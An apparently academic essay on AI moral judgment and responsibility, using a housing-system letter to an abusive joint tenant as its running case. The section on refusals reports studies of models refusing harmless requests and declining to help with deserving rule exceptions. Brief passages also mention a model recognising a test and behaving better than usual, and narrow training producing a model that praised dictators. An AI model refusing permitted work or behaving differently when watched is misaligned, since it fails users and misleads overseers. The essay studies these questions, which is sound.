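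Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't considered that the bomb will come out too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of them until the bomb explodes.

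The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that better rules wouldn't enable computers to tell which facts matter in a situation. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age and past races, but one day a quarrel between the jockey and the owner may matter more. Nobody could list every such fact in advance. Rules about when each fact matters would need further rules about when to apply them, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and practised skills, so what matters in a situation simply stands out to them.

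Language models avoid part of this problem. Nobody wrote rules of relevance into them, and attention weighs all the available tokens without first proving which ones it can ignore. If a prompt mentions that the bomb is on the wagon, a current model will probably notice the danger. Dreyfus's argument against written rules doesn't apply to these models, and their success might even support his view that relevance was never a matter of explicit rules. Lazar similarly argues that AI agents will meet too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover, so they will have to recognise reasons themselves. Dreyfus doubted that they could, and later argued that a neural network without human needs and a human body might generalise from its examples in ways that make no sense to people.

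The remaining problem is deciding what to put in the prompt. A system that can search the association's records may still fail to check whether Dean is a joint tenant. The developer could avoid this by including every record each time, but long prompts cause other problems. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with false premises. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with prompts of about 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000 tokens, though it did not become more likely to accept the false premises.

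### Irrelevant details and missing ones

Most moral test cases don't test whether a model can tell which facts matter, because their writers left out nearly all the irrelevant ones. Rubric-based tests share this limitation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public on 12 published cases and then on 12 new ones that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. Other people judged pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Every model did at least as well as the public at identifying what mattered morally in the published cases, but three of the six did worse than the public on the new ones.

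The differences were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated log-odds of −0.35 against the public, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time:

1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41

The researchers had also picked the best human answer for each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

The study also tested whether models recognise that they need more information. Four of the six did better than the public on the published cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did on the new ones. Even a good result would be limited evidence, because the researchers asked the models what else would be worth knowing, while the tenant needs a system that asks unprompted whether Dean still has a key.

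In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short emotional passages to moral questions. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them. After unpleasant passages, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action in easy cases fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong.

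These were the largest effects, and emotion doesn't explain all of them. In the easy cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any passage, unpleasant or not. But for Gemma, the unpleasant content clearly mattered. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help.

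Lazar's group reached a much more optimistic conclusion using the same passages. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list everything morally relevant in each. They then added the emotional passages, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to the cases and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed but seemed to have little effect on their content.

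Both results can be right, because the studies tested different things.

| | Shaw and colleagues | Kilov and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose an action or give a verdict | List the morally relevant features |
| Models | Mostly small ones, plus GPT-4.1 | Eight newer and mostly much larger ones |
| Reasoning before answering | Mostly none | High |
| Measure | Change in the probability of an answer | Similarity of the lists |

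The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the small models. In the other study, a very small model did badly, with similarity scores that sometimes fell to the level for unrelated cases. But a model can also identify a fact without giving it the right weight. A caseworker in a bad mood may list the same facts about an applicant as she would on a good day, yet refuse the application. Libert and colleagues found that merely rewording a situation can change what a model does, so a model that lists the same facts each time may still make different choices.

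The similarity score could also miss an important omission. It matches each feature in one list with the closest feature in the other and averages the results. Suppose a model lists ten features of the tenant's case but, in the noisy version, leaves out that Dean has a key. If nine features match at 0.86 and the missing one matches only loosely at 0.61, the average is still 0.835, which looks like success. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes, and that a model that always gave the same generic list would score perfectly.

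### Judging a scene from video

A model given a video has to pick out more of the relevant facts itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed models clips filmed from a camera wearer's point of view and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to help without getting stuck too. The best model got both answers right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers examined errors in 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

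The gap depends on there being one best answer, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, argue that some of the benchmark's answers were poor. For someone in the middle of mowing a lawn, it recommended raking up the clippings, when the obvious next step was to finish the strip. Their own test has no menu of options. A model must propose actions and support them with visible facts and reasons, and its score is

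R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

where Q_A measures how well its actions match those that human annotators considered reasonable, Q_F does the same for the facts, and Q_S measures whether it connects the right facts and reasons to each action. Because the three are multiplied, a sensible action with the wrong reasons loses marks, though not many. When the researchers replaced only the reasons in the annotators' own answers, the score was still 0.83.

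The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385. Scores can be low even for sensible choices, because the annotators couldn't list every reasonable action. When three people each chose an action for 30 of the clips, they averaged only 0.257 against the annotators' lists. The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one clip, the wearer holds out a badminton shuttlecock to a nearby player. One model recognised the game but missed what was happening between the two people. It predicted a serve over the net and gave reasons that would fit almost any rally.

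### Refusing harmless requests and upholding bad rules

Chatbots also misjudge situations when they refuse harmless requests. Early tests used questions that only sound dangerous, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 32 models, in which models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a correlation of 0.89.

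Newer models seem to have improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. It says Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safeguards can still flag questions by mistake. In outside tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to another model.

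Some requests do involve breaking a rule, and the model then has to judge whether the rule deserves to be followed. Suppose the association requires all joint tenants to sign a request for new locks, and the tenant asks how to get them changed without Dean's signature. The rule is sensible, but following it here could get her killed. Pattison and colleagues call it "blind refusal" when a model declines to help someone get round a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. They had a language model generate 1,290 requests for help getting round rules made by governments, employers, landlords and others. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, some came from people with no authority to make them, and some were sound but the situation justified an exception. Control cases involved fair rules with no excuse for breaking them.

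Across 18 versions from seven model families, models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests that deserved help. More than half of these requests might have required dangerous knowledge to answer usefully, such as how to defeat a security system, but models also declined 59.6% of the requests that carried no such risk. They helped least often, 22.7% of the time, when a sound rule had a good exception, as in the tenant's case.

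The 75.4% figure probably overstates the problem because it includes replies that offered sympathy or explained how to complain but didn't help the user break the rule. A chatbot gets only the user's side of the story, and a careful adviser might also suggest complaining first. But the differences between models are harder to excuse. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with about one in ten of the deserving requests. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them, but also with 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive and not much better at telling good rules from bad ones.

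In 56.5% of the refusals, the model had discussed whether something was wrong with the rule, though human reviewers thought this figure was too high. In those cases the model saw that the rule might not deserve to be followed and still didn't help, so a user like the tenant would be little better off than if it had missed the exception. Lazar blames post-training, which teaches models to obey rules themselves and may also lead them to enforce rules on users.

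### Privacy as contextual integrity

Privacy depends on all three kinds of context. The tenant's address isn't a secret, since her neighbours and the postman know it, but it would be terrible to give it to Dean after she moves. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains such cases with a theory she calls contextual integrity. Privacy, in her view, isn't secrecy or control over information. It means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people share it. To describe a flow, one has to specify five things:

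- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a particular job

Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow wrong. The association may give the tenant's address to a locksmith so that he can find the flat and do the job, but not to Dean. The locksmith may not use the address to sell her insurance. A filter that only looks for addresses would have to withhold the address from both the locksmith and Dean or let both have it.

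Guangzhi Sun and colleagues used the theory in a 2025 test called CASE-Bench, which presents the same request in different contexts and checks whether models change their judgment of whether it is safe to answer. According to Pattison and colleagues, the commercial models failed to follow changes of context that people recognised. However, the test measures whether models judge requests to be safe, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model would give away an address. Developers have also released much better models since then.

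The theory also has a problem similar to blind refusal, because the established norms of a setting can be bad. If landlords had always discussed a wife's tenancy with her husband, doing so would fit the norm and still be wrong. Nissenbaum answers that we should also judge norms by the interests they affect and by the purposes of the setting, which for housing surely include giving people a safe place to live. A system that had learned only how landlords usually share information would write to both joint tenants about the new locks.

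## Whether a system that understood would be responsible, and its designers less so

Suppose the system does write to both joint tenants, and Dean is waiting outside the flat when the locksmith arrives. Suppose also that the system had understood the tenant's message. Before sending the letter, it wrote in its reasoning that Dean had threatened her and that a letter could put her in danger. A caseworker who knew this and sent the letter would deserve blame. We would need an argument to blame the system in the same way, and another to blame its developer less because the system knew better.

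### Moral agents with and without minds

Philosophers disagree about what something needs to be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require very little. Their agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without any stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any of its actions violates that threshold. It doesn't need free will, feelings or mental states, so animals, organisations and software can all be moral agents.

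Whether something meets these conditions depends on how much detail we describe it in. A tenant sees a chatbot that adapts to her, while the developer sees a model whose weights stay the same. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this contrast to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It claims that if a program can't modify the table that controls it, the designer's view shows that it isn't a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. A language model with frozen weights seems similar, although its answers vary with the prompt.

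Floridi and Sanders wouldn't necessarily blame the housing system, because they separate being the source of an evil from being responsible for it. Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects this separation because she thinks calling something a moral agent implies that we can praise or blame it. Much of this disagreement is about words. An engineer may find it useful to call software evil when it crosses a set threshold, but the tenant still wouldn't know who wronged her.

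Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) gives a more traditional account, in which an agent must meet five conditions. It has mental states, including an intention to act; it acts outwardly; its mental states cause the act; the act has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and each have a gun within reach. John forms the intention to shoot her and Jack doesn't. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

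Some computer systems are unpredictable too, but Johnson says we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way people are. That is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be, as she concludes. Many philosophers also understand control as the ability to respond to reasons, which involves nothing mysterious. On their view, we would ask whether Jack would have acted differently if he'd had a better reason to, and we can ask the same about a machine.

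Véliz objects that machines don't feel. She imagines "moral zombies", beings that behave exactly like moral people but have no experiences. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it has no idea what aching arms feel like, so for Véliz it is following an instruction rather than acting on a reason. Some of her argument applies mainly to older software. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, but people now routinely change language models' answers this way, sometimes too easily. Her deeper claim is that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. This is the sentimentalist view again, and it would rule out holding the housing system responsible, however well it reasoned.

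### Acting wrongly and being accountable for it

Semler takes a position between these. She distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that we can also hold accountable. To act wrongly, an agent must act on mental states such as beliefs and desires, and it must have moral concepts. To be accountable, it must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Her examples show how an agent can have some of these abilities without the others.

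| | Acts on mental states | Has moral concepts | Responds to moral reasons | Has enough moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of ice that someone slips on | No | No | No | No |
| Lion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Psychopath, on one common description | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Huckleberry Finn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Huck, the teenager in Mark Twain's novel, helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Huck responds to what makes helping right, but Semler thinks he understands too little to deserve full moral credit.

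One might object that the psychopath and Huck are only partly responsible, and that there is no separate category of agents who can act wrongly without being responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas an agent either can do wrong or can't. She also points out that we already separate wrongdoing from responsibility in individual cases. If someone forces a man to steal a coworker's dog, the theft is still wrong, though the man may not be responsible for it.

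By this standard, the housing system would probably meet the requirement for moral concepts most easily. One test for concepts is whether someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute, and language models easily recombine ideas like this. The main obstacle is that the system would need mental states, which Semler denies AI systems have. If a newer model were stable enough to meet her objection, it might be able to act wrongly in her sense. It would still need the other two abilities before we could blame it.

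### The psychopath and the hedge fund manager

People with psychopathy are the usual test case for whether knowing moral rules is enough for blame. They can often say which acts are wrong, but they seem to feel no guilt about doing them. On the description Semler uses, psychopaths don't see the wrongness of hurting someone as a reason to stop, so they act wrongly but aren't accountable. Véliz reaches a similar conclusion and cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths shouldn't count as full moral agents, partly because they aren't responsible for being the way they are.

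Many people would blame the psychopath anyway. He knows that he is hurting someone, he would stop if a police officer walked in, and his indifference is part of what his victim resents. Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who raises the price of a medicine while admitting that this is wrong, also fails to treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it, and he seems clearly to blame. Semler can answer that blame depends on the capacity to respond to moral reasons. The manager presumably has that capacity and doesn't use it, while the psychopath may lack it.

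These are hard to tell apart from outside. Semler notes that few studies examine psychopaths' moral reasoning, few of those include clinical psychopaths, and the findings often conflict. Researchers also don't know whether psychopaths believe the moral judgments they report, and the same problem is familiar with language models.

The comparison gives some reason to think that knowing the rules isn't enough for blame, but it doesn't show that feeling is what's missing. A psychopath, as both philosophers describe him, has no moral emotions and isn't moved by moral reasons, but a machine might have no emotions and still be moved by such reasons every time. Véliz cites evidence that the psychopaths who are least sensitive to pain tend to be the most callous, which suggests that feeling helps people care about others. There may be other ways to get a system to give weight to others' interests.

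The system that recognised the danger and sent the letter looks more like the psychopath or the manager than like someone who made an honest mistake. The developer could find out which of the two it resembles by making the danger more extreme. If the system held the letter back when Dean had said he was on his way with petrol, it would have at least some capacity to respond to the reason. If it sent the letter however extreme the danger was, it could describe the reason but not respond to it.

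### Two arguments from 2026

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a being without feelings could have a sense of justice. They start from John Rawls's account of what makes someone a person for political purposes. Such a person can form, revise and pursue a view of what is good for them, and has a sense of justice, which means acting from fair principles and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls contrasts this with someone who keeps to fair terms only while they suit him. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that person falls short because his commitment is fragile, whatever he feels. On their view, a system would act from a principle if it understood the principle, applied it and kept to it even when breaking it would serve the system's own ends.

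Researchers can test this more thoroughly in machines than in people. They could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and check whether it defends equal rights both times. They can also alter its internal activity to see which considerations drive its conclusions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's motives, because we can't be certain of people's motives either (Kant thought we can't be certain even of our own).

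Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find "considerable normative competence" in current models, which can explain the main theories of justice, identify what matters in new cases and follow long documents of norms. They also say that models' judgments vary less with framing than a typical person's. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Libert and colleagues, in which rewording a situation often changed what a model did. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current systems are persons in Rawls's sense, or that future ones will be unless developers deliberately build them that way. Their argument concerns political standing, so it supports blaming such a system only indirectly.

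Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems trained by optimisation can't be governed by norms. A filter can enforce a rule such as "do not output X", but a norm such as "do not assert anything without good evidence" applies to situations nobody foresaw. Sarma thinks that an agent governed by norms needs some boundaries it won't trade for anything, and a mechanism that stops it before it crosses one. If a plane's instruments contradict one another, the autopilot keeps calculating, but a human pilot realises that continuing would be wrong.

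Post-training, by contrast, combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single reward. Suppose, to simplify, that the reward for a reply is

h − λd

where h is how helpful the reply is, d is how dangerous it is and λ is the weight given to danger. However large λ is, enough extra helpfulness will make up for the danger. Sarma concludes that such a system has no real boundaries, and that this isn't a fault that better training could correct.

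This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it describes how training scores a reply rather than how the trained model works. No reward is calculated while the model answers a tenant, and a network can learn something more precise than the score used to train it, as did the one that learned to add numbers on a circle. Sarma's standard also seems too strict for people. A committed utilitarian may believe that any value can be traded for enough of another, but we can still blame her for lying to us.

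### Whether blaming a system would make sense

Even if a system responded to moral reasons, it might be strange to blame it. When we blame a person, we usually want them to see what they did, regret it and make up for it. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be for show, because a being that values nothing can't lose anything. Semler thinks that machines could be moral agents without consciousness, but agrees that lacking it would exclude them from some roles in the moral community.

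It is also unclear what the tenant would be blaming. The same weights may be answering thousands of other people, and the run that produced the letter ended when it was sent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the related problem that Rawls's persons exercise their abilities over a whole life, so it is doubtful that a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could be one.

A society could still impose penalties on AI systems. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities assign when this is useful, without first settling whether the system is conscious. They point out that a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. The sale helps the person who was harmed, but it doesn't imply that the ship did anything wrong.

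### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Suppose a future housing system meets all these conditions and is to blame for the letter. Its developer would be less to blame only if there were a fixed amount of blame to share out. Compensation does work roughly like this. If the tenant is owed £3,000 and the association pays it all, the developer doesn't have to pay her again.

How much blame a person deserves, by contrast, depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead. Suppose a manager wants to refuse an applicant he dislikes and persuades nine colleagues, who all know the reason, to sign the refusal with him. If blame were a fixed amount divided equally among the signers, he would have a tenth of it and could reduce his share further by finding more people to sign. But he has done the same thing for the same reason, and has also drawn nine other people into it.

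Other people's conduct can still affect how much blame someone deserves by changing these facts about her. If a manager hires an accountant with excellent references and he steals from tenants, she is less to blame because she had good reason to trust him. But she would have the same excuse if she had kept the money in a well-tested safe and the lock had failed, even though a safe can't take on any of her blame. If she had known about the thefts and ignored them, the accountant's guilt wouldn't excuse her at all.

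A developer can have an excuse if it had good reason to expect the system to behave well, whether the system was a moral agent or a tool. Véliz warns that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build them will escape blame and become more reckless. She may well be right about how people would react, and that is a reason to be careful about what we call these systems, but it doesn't show that they couldn't be moral agents.

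Johnson reaches a similar conclusion about designers without treating machines as agents. She describes a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but what they did explains why the mine was there and why it exploded. She also imagines a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes, until its designer no longer knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this ignorance is no excuse, because releasing a program you can't predict is itself risky.

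### Parents, employers and commanders

Parents seem to become less responsible for what their children do as the children become more responsible, but this is because they lose the power and the right to supervise them, not because blame passes from parent to child. If a six-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, we ask where his parents were, but we don't ask this about a man of thirty. The man's father would still be to blame for talking him into a burglary, even though the son was old enough to know better.

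An employer is often less to blame when a competent employee knowingly does wrong, which makes it attractive to argue the same about designers. But this assumes that the employer chose the employee carefully, gave sensible instructions and checked the work. If the association paid caseworkers a bonus for every applicant they refused, both it and the caseworkers would be to blame for the unfair refusals that followed.

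In the clearest case, a commander orders a soldier to shoot prisoners, and the soldier does so, knowing that it is murder. The soldier's understanding makes him guilty, but it doesn't make the commander less guilty. A commander who gave no such order but knew about the killings and let them continue would also be to blame.

Designers have more control than parents, employers or commanders in at least one way, because they choose much of what the system is disposed to do. Parents influence a child's character, employers hire people whose characters have already formed, and commanders train soldiers who can still refuse. Designers select the data, write the norms and decide which answers to reward. If parents could set a child's honesty before birth and chose to set it low, they would bear a great deal of responsibility for the child's lies. We might also wonder whether the lies were entirely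 the child's own doing, though nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either.

This control is far from complete. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code didn't mean to produce a model that praised dictators. Developers might once have had a good excuse for such a surprise, but they now know that narrow training can have broad effects, so they have a reason to check for them.

Developers can also copy a disposition, which makes small faults matter more. Suppose a caseworker has a habit that leads to one dangerous letter in every 10,000 cases. If she handles 2,000 cases a year, she will send one about every five years. If a system with the same habit handles five million cases a year, across hundreds of landlords, it will send about 500.

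Finally, a developer can test the system before any tenants use it. The developer can more or less put a model through a thousand imaginary emergencies, wipe its memory after each one and correct its character before release, which nobody can do with a new caseworker. These tests may not be conclusive, since a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. A developer misled in this way might have a partial excuse, but only if it had taken the possibility seriously.

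In the tenant's case, suppose the developer trained the system to notify every joint tenant and never tested it on a message that mentioned violence. The developer is to blame for that whether or not the system understood the danger. If the system did understand, the developer may be more to blame, because a few tests would have shown the system describing the threat and then sending the letter. The system's understanding also doesn't excuse the association for letting it send letters that nobody had read.

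The developer would have a much better excuse if it had tested the system on 1,000 varied messages like hers and the system had held the letter back every time. The developer could then be fairly confident that the system would fail in fewer than about three such cases in 1,000, provided the test messages resembled those that real tenants send. The same results would excuse the developer just as well if the safeguard were a simple filter that stopped any letter about a tenant who had reported a threat.

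## Whether anyone is responsible when a system does not understand

Suppose the housing system understood nothing when it wrote to Dean. It sent the letter because letters to joint tenants usually follow requests for new locks. We can't sensibly blame the system, so the blame seems to belong to the people who built or deployed it. But none of them decided to send that letter, and perhaps none could have predicted it. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in cases like this.

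### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some of the things that learning machines do, neither the makers nor the users had enough control or foresight.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
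4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose makers supply instructions describing what the machines will do. These instructions give the user control over the machine and responsibility for it. If someone burns his house down with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, but if the candle exploded, its maker is. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because nobody can write down in advance everything it will do.

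Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker can point out that the lift had been changing its own settings since it went into service. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias doesn't regard the mistake as a defect.

Most language models don't learn like this, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. But Matthias also argues that a neural network stores what it has learned in a form its makers can't read, so they can only test it and watch what it does. That argument is still relevant to the housing system, because researchers can now find some of a model's internal features but can't predict from these how it will answer every tenant.

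### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

Sparrow considers whether we could blame the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself. If the programmers told the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, he thinks responsibility passes to the army. Even if they didn't, he thinks they become less responsible as the aircraft becomes more autonomous, like parents whose children have left home. The officer is like one who orders artillery fire and is responsible for shells that miss. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks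 it is unfair to blame the officer for its choices. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because he thinks that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.

Part of this argument depends on the claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. A soldier who shoots prisoners on his commander's orders is a counterexample, since both men are to blame.

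Sparrow also compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them. He thinks nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. This seems wrong. If a commander arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a village, we blame him for the villagers they shoot, and using children makes it worse. He didn't control each shot, but he gave guns to children he knew couldn't judge when to fire.

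### Foreseeing a kind of failure

The commander could easily have predicted that some villagers would die, even though he couldn't have predicted which ones. Many critics make this point against the claim that makers and users lack foresight. Matthias rejects statistical predictions, arguing that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, a particular lift could still go wrong.

But we often blame people who had no such certainty. A man who drives past a school at 70 miles an hour can't predict which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all. Similarly, suppose the housing system wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the applicants who would pay their rent, and that its errors are independent. The developer should expect it to be right about any particular one of them. But for 5,000 such applicants, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

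1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The developer can be almost certain that the system will wrong somebody.

People who foresee a kind of harm have a duty to take care. They are to blame if they neglect that duty, not merely because they foresaw the harm. Vaccine makers, for example, know that a few people will react badly, but we don't blame them if the vaccine is worth the risk, they made it as safe as they reasonably could and they warned people.

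In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can't control or predict. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. She is negligent, because she failed to take reasonable care. If she had known that the risk was high and sent the vehicle anyway, she would have been reckless. Either way she is to blame, although she couldn't have foreseen that particular accident. Königs credits this point to several earlier writers, including Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer.

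Oimann and Tollon report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about control. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon may have no control over the harm it does, but he controls the risk of that harm because he could have chosen not to send it out.

Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, argues that machines are autonomous only in a weak sense, because they choose how to reach a goal but someone else chooses the goal. He compares them to a dog whose owner orders it to destroy a neighbour's furniture. The dog decides how to do it, but the owner is responsible for the damage. The comparison fits when the owner wanted the harm, but nobody told the housing system to endanger a tenant. The association is more like a man who tells his dog to fetch a ball, only for it to bite a child on the way. Whether he is to blame depends on what he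 knew about the dog and whether he should have kept it on a lead, which is again a question of negligence.

Königs then poses a dilemma for people who believe in responsibility gaps. They could say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, but this is very implausible. Otherwise, they need to describe a case in which everyone took proper care and nobody is responsible because of the machine's autonomy. When a boiler bursts despite good maintenance, nobody may be to blame, but we call this an accident, not a responsibility gap.

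One possible answer is that the system replaces someone we could have blamed, without excusing anyone. Suppose caseworkers used to write all the association's letters, and once a year one of them carelessly put a tenant in danger. The tenant could blame that caseworker. The association then switches to a thoroughly tested system that makes the same mistake once in five years. When it does, perhaps nobody has been careless. Himmelreich includes a similar comparison in his definition of a gap, which requires that a person who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that this depends on how we imagine the person. That is true in general, but here we can look at how caseworkers used to do the job.

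*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute to people and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. The association's new system could produce such a mismatch, but tenants would be much safer than before, so it isn't obvious that they would have reason to complain.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

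Other critics question whether responsibility always requires control and foresight. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can be answerable for harm they couldn't have prevented. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict answerability because it doesn't require fault.

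Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Perhaps he was alert and driving slowly when the child ran out from behind a parked van. It would be callous of him to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to ask the driver what happened, and that he owes them an answer. The answer may be short. He could say that he did his best and couldn't stop in time, which would also assure them that he took their child's safety seriously.

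Kiener explains why the driver owes them this with an idea from the philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, it remains a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver fulfilled his duty to guard against hitting anyone, but the child still died, so Kiener thinks the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

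David Shoemaker's view conflicts with this. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. But he could still agree that the driver should speak to the parents. The disagreement would then be largely about whether to call this duty a form of responsibility.

Kiener thinks that many people will be answerable when an AI system causes harm. He imagines a self-driving car whose software makes it speed up when the road looks clear. Carol designed the software, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks that both Carol and Dan must answer for it even if neither was careless, and so must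 any testers, regulators and others who contributed. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

He admits that abundance causes its own problems. We can't demand answers from everyone who contributed to an accident, and picking a few people arbitrarily would be unfair. These problems may be less serious than he suggests, because organisations often choose someone to answer for them.

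Kiener's argument refutes only part of Matthias's. Matthias says that by calling someone responsible we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that it is right to resent, blame or praise her. If Kiener is right, somebody will usually owe the tenant an explanation, but there may still be nobody she could fairly blame. Kiener replies that once we have a good system for making people answer for harm, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. This may not satisfy a tenant who wants someone punished, though an explanation, an apology and somewhere safe to live would probably do her more good than having someone to blame.

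### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process in which we blame some people, ask others to explain themselves, and adjust these practices as circumstances change. On this view, AI may complicate holding people responsible, but it does not prevent it.

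Oimann and Tollon think an older dispute underlies disagreements like this one. Philosophers used to assume that we can rightly hold a person responsible only because she already is responsible, which depends on facts about her, such as whether she had control. In 1962 Peter Strawson reversed this order by arguing that our practice of holding one another responsible, through reactions like resentment and gratitude, makes people responsible.

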